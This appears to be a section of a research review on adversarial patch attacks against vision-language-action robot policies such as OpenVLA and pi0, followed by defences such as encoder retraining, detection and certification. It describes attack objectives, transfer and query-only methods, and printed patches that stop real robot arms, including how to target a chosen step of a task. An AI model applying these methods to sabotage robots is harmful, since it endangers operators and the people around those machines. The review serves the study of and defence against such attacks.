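According to Xu and colleagues, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) was the first systematic study of patch attacks on VLAs. OpenVLA's action tokens have a numerical order, so an attacker can measure how far a wrong movement is from the right one. One of the paper's attacks, UADA, optimises the patch to maximise that distance. Another, UPA, pushes the direction of the hand's movement away from the correct one, and a third, TMA, aims for a movement the attacker chooses. All three require access to all of the model's parameters. When Xu and colleagues ran UADA and UPA again, OpenVLA succeeded in 2.6% of attempts under each attack.

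Their own attack, the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA), needs only the encoders and ignores the robot's actions altogether. It changes how closely the image vectors match the instruction vectors, and it makes the image vectors differ from their clean versions. For the latter, it maximises

−(1/N) Σ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ].

Here pᵢ is the vector for square i of the clean image, p′ᵢ is the vector for the same square with the patch present, N is the number of squares, and τ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when a square's clean vector is more similar to its own new vector than to any other square's new vector. If there are two squares, τ is 0.1, and the first square's clean vector has a similarity of 0.9 to its own new vector and 0.1 to the other's, the fraction is 0.9997. If the patch lowers the 0.9 to 0.1, the fraction drops to 0.5, because the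 clean vector is now equally similar to both new vectors.

The table gives the average success rates on LIBERO.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Disrupting the encoder was enough to disrupt the actions. In OpenVLA, a patch in the top left corner drew the instruction words' attention away from the arm and the objects, while a random patch hardly changed it. Corner patches had a similar influence on segmentation networks with global attention.

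OpenVLA has one camera and the other two policies have two, so Xu and colleagues suggest that extra views may protect a robot, but the models also differ in other ways. For the two-camera policies, the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, which a single printed sheet could not reproduce.

The patches tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfitted to the arm, which appears in every training image taken by the main camera.

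### Attacking a policy without its weights

An attacker rarely has the weights of the robot in front of them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, therefore trained a universal patch on OpenVLA and used it on other policies. Their reasoning is that different policies have similar feature spaces. If a matrix M approximately converts the features of the substitute model into those of the victim, and a patch moves the substitute's features by Δz, then the victim's features move by Δg, where

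‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which M can scale a vector, and ε is an upper bound on the part of the change that M does not capture. If σ = 0.5, ε = 2 and the substitute's features move by 10, the victim's features must move by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, and that the two sets of features agreed almost perfectly along their best-matched directions. But σ depends on the worst-matched direction, so the formula guarantees nothing if M shrinks some direction to nearly zero. The formula gives a reason to expect patches to transfer, but it doesn't prove that a particular patch will.

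The researchers made one patch on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO and another on a version trained on recordings of real robots. They tested both in the LIBERO simulator, although the paper calls the second setting "physical".

| Victim | No patch | Patch made with LIBERO data | Patch made with real-robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
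| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

An attacker who trains on the victim's own benchmark has a clear advantage against OpenVLA-OFT, and many published success rates depend on this advantage. OpenVLA-OFT is also closely related to the substitute model, whereas π0 has a different design and training history and lost less than nine points. Lu and colleagues report no random-patch control for these transfers. In their white-box test, random noise lowered OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 71.7%, so a similar effect could explain much of the loss on π0 but not the losses on OpenVLA-OFT.

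Their method also directs attention to the patch, gives the patch a meaning that conflicts with the instruction, and trains it against small opposing perturbations. Removing any one of these weakened the attack on OpenVLA-OFT by at most two points. Removing the objective that moves the features raised the model's task success under attack from 61.5% to 85.75%. Feature objectives come from earlier transfer attacks on image networks, so the attack depended most on an inherited component.

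Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, obtained much stronger transfer to π0. They trained the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot policy that also draws on predictions of how the scene will change. They tested it on two other world action models and two VLAs without using any information from those four models. The patch was a 25-centimetre square on the table, under the object the robot had to handle. The simulator rendered it in correct perspective for both cameras and hid the parts behind other objects.

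| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

Here π0 was the most vulnerable policy, although it had been the most robust of the three that Xu and colleagues attacked. Robustness to one patch is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

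Placement explains much of the patch's strength. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to a fixed position elsewhere on the table, the policies' success rates ranged from 50.5% to 91%, depending on the policy and the position. Lu and colleagues had chosen not to cover objects, which may help explain their weaker result on π0. When Liu and colleagues ran Lu's method with the new substitute model and placement, π0's success rate fell to 49%.

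The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 80% of the time with the adversarial patch, compared with 88% with a random one. FastWAM succeeded 58% of the time with one of the two adversarial patches and 55% with the random patch, so optimising that patch had added nothing on those tasks.

Because the attack depends on where the patch is placed, an attacker can also choose which part of a task fails. The researchers put the patch under the second object in six tasks that involved moving two objects, and the robot succeeded in only seven of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, it had finished with the first object before it failed. This test had no random-patch control, but random patches had left success rates of 42% to 82% on the suite that contains these tasks.

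An attacker may not need a substitute model at all. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, assume that the attacker can send images and instructions to the victim and see the actions it returns. Their method, DURA, tries many random variations of the patch and estimates the direction of improvement from

g = (1/K) Σ (Lₖ − b) · c · eₖ.

Here eₖ is the random change in variation k, Lₖ is the resulting loss, b is a reference value such as the average loss, and c is a constant. Suppose a change of +1 gives a loss of 3, a change of −1 gives a loss of 1, and b is 2. With c = 1, the estimate is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/2 = 1. The loss rises in the positive direction, so the attacker makes a negative change.

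DURA searches among the images that a pretrained image generator can produce, so the patch looks like an ordinary picture. Without a patch, OpenVLA succeeded 76.5% of the time on LIBERO. An ordinary picture of the same kind lowered this to 60.5%, and the DURA patch lowered it to 14%. For π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the corresponding rates were 85.5%, 79.2% and 0%. The default budget is 204,800 queries per patch, which is feasible for someone with their own copy of the robot's software, but the provider of an online service could notice or limit that many requests.

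Attackers could also use public encoders. OpenVLA combines features from DINOv2 and SigLIP, two encoders that anyone can download, and EDPA needs only the encoders. The older results on shared backbones and on Segment Anything's encoder support the concern. However, Xu and colleagues took the encoder from each policy they attacked, so their results do not establish that the original public version would be enough to attack a policy whose developer has fine-tuned the encoder.

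Most of these methods combine older techniques with new objectives. They train one patch on many images, as Brown and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues also apply EOT by varying the patch's position, skew and rotation during training, and Liu and colleagues do so by varying its rotation, brightness and contrast. Neither group attacks an ensemble or uses MI-FGSM. They optimise their patches with the standard optimisers AdamW and Adam, which also keep a running average of gradients but do not take MI-FGSM's sign step. The new objectives target, for example, the link between words and image regions, or the features from which the policy computes its actions.

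### Printed patches and real robot arms

All the success rates so far come from simulation. The most detailed test on real hardware is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They assume that an attacker sees only the opening frames of a task and then has to settle on one fixed patch. Their method works as follows:

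1. Find the small region of the last observed frame to which the instruction's words give the most attention, and put the patch there.
2. Optimise the patch to shift the attention of the instruction's nouns, such as "bowl", away from the objects they name.
3. At the same time, push the arm in the direction that would bend its path most sharply.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre square and mounted it on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. With OpenVLA controlling the robot arm, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

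The test did not include a harmless printed square for comparison. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a random patch reduced OpenVLA's performance by 21 points on average and by 27 on the worst-affected suite. If a harmless square had a similar effect on the real arm, the adversarial pattern would still account for more than 20 points of each loss in the test.

Han and colleagues printed a DURA patch and tested it on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the patch into view, continued when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. The repetition makes a coincidental failure unlikely, but they describe only this one task and give no success rate for the real arm.

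Other evidence from real robots is more limited. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view, but they did not report how often it succeeded without the patch. In the main text of their paper, Liu and colleagues say only that their printed patches disrupted the robot's tasks. *CertVLA* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that a physical patch reduced the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 90% to 40%.

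These results are much stronger than those from the roadside billboards and posters, which had only modest effects on segmentation. A robot at a table is an easier target than a passing car, whose view of a poster keeps changing. In both the Wang and the Han experiments, the camera was fixed and close to the patch, and Wang and colleagues also kept their patch facing the lens. The success on robot arms is therefore good evidence about fixed workstations but weaker evidence about mobile robots. Liu and colleagues' simulations include a moving wrist camera, but they did not test whether the patch still works when it is printed and seen through a real lens.

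### Whether later frames correct the error

Unlike a classifier that labels a single frame, a robot can use later camera images to move its hand back after an error. Wang and colleagues found that the robot typically recovered after a brief deviation when they made a patch from the first 30 frames with the older UPA method. Their own patch mostly changed the direction of the next movement by 30 to 60 degrees, and OpenVLA failed in 81% of attempts.

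With only ten observed frames, the failure rate averaged 58.7%. It was 33.4% on the Spatial suite, where the movements are short and the robot had time to correct small deviations. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a random patch caused a 34.8% failure rate on the same suite. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that feedback can cancel most of the additional effect of a weak attack.

The attacker also has little time. Computing the patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, while the longest LIBERO task lasts at most 26 seconds at 20 steps per second. The attacker would therefore have to watch the robot do a task once and put up the patch before the robot did it again, which is realistic for repetitive work.

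In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the patch disappears partway through a task. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in simulation using EDPA. With the patch present throughout, the success rate on the Long suite fell from 91% to 9%, while with a random patch it fell to 80%. They then saved the simulation state at various moments, removed the patch and let the unmodified policy continue for its remaining steps.

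Success after removal might be low simply because large errors of any kind push the arm off course. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran two further controls without a patch, in which they added errors to the robot's actions as large as those the adversarial patch had caused. The errors had a new random direction each time in one control and kept the same random direction throughout in the other.

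The table shows how often the robot still completed its task on the Long suite. A chunk is eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the count starts when the patch first clearly affects the actions.

| Chunks before removal | Adversarial patch | Equal errors, one direction | Equal errors, random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
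| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

The robot finished all of the tasks without any disturbance, but barely a third after two seconds of attack, even though every later image was clean. Feedback corrected most errors of the same size that did not come from the patch, including those that always pushed in one direction. Results on the Goal suite were similar. After five chunks, the robot finished 39.3% of tasks with the adversarial patch and 85.4% with errors of the same size in one direction.

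Wu and colleagues do not know exactly why the adversarial errors are harder to undo. Errors in consecutive chunks pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.37 for a random patch, but the one-direction control shows that consistency alone does not explain the difference. The patch may push the arm into positions that are rare in its training data, where the policy performs badly even with a clear view.

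The failures were not physically irreversible. No object left the workspace, and every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of steps, so with more time it might have recovered in some cases. Similarly, the Franka arm in Han and colleagues' experiment continued once the patch was gone. Their patch had made the arm stand still, so it resumed from close to where it had stopped.

### Defences built for robot policies

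Research on defences has concentrated on the network, but speed limits, force limits and emergency stops act on a robot's movements regardless of why the network produced them. The attack studies do not show how much damage these safeguards would prevent, because they mainly measure whether a task succeeds, and a robot that fails to pick up a bowl has not necessarily endangered anyone.

Simple image processing did little against Wang and colleagues' patch. JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate from 81% to 79.2%, and blur lowered it to 80.2%. The strong colours of a patch are harder to remove than faint noise. JPEG compression had worked better against faint noise on segmentation networks, at least until the attack was designed to account for it.

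Xu and colleagues instead retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder. They minimised the sum of two distances, with equal weight:

‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The first distance keeps the features of clean images unchanged, so the rest of the policy needs no retraining. The second makes the features of a patched image match those of the clean image. The patch keeps changing during training, and the researchers periodically restart it from random noise so that the encoder does not learn to ignore just one pattern.

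| Patch | Success, original encoder | Success, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

The retrained encoder made random patches almost harmless with little downside, but it restored less than half of the original success on average against adversarial patches. The robot still failed in 91% of attempts on the Long suite under EDPA.

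Timing matters as much as accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained an add-on for OpenVLA-OFT on situations that an attack had produced, and switched it on while the patch was still in view. In cases chosen because the robot could in principle recover, it completed 7.7% of the Long suite tasks without the add-on, 47.4% when the add-on started after one chunk of actions, and 20.5% when it started after five. On the Goal suite, the figures were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about as well, so the advantage came from acting early rather than from the training method.

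A defence can also do harm when there is no attack. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) found an internal feature of a VLA that indicates when a patch is present. Suppressing this feature only when a detector reported an attack improved success under intermittent UADA attacks, but suppressing it all the time made the robot perform substantially worse. The approach doesn't require retraining the policy, but it depends on a detector that an informed attacker would try to evade.

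*CertVLA* adapts certification to robot policies. It reports how many tasks the robot completes with the defence switched on, and how many of those it completes with every decision meeting the conditions of the certificate. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT reached 94% on both measures. A version of the original OpenVLA also completed 94% of its tasks, but only 82.5% with every decision certified. In the real-robot test where a patch had cut π0.5's success rate to 40%, the defence raised it to 60%, and half of those successes had every decision certified.
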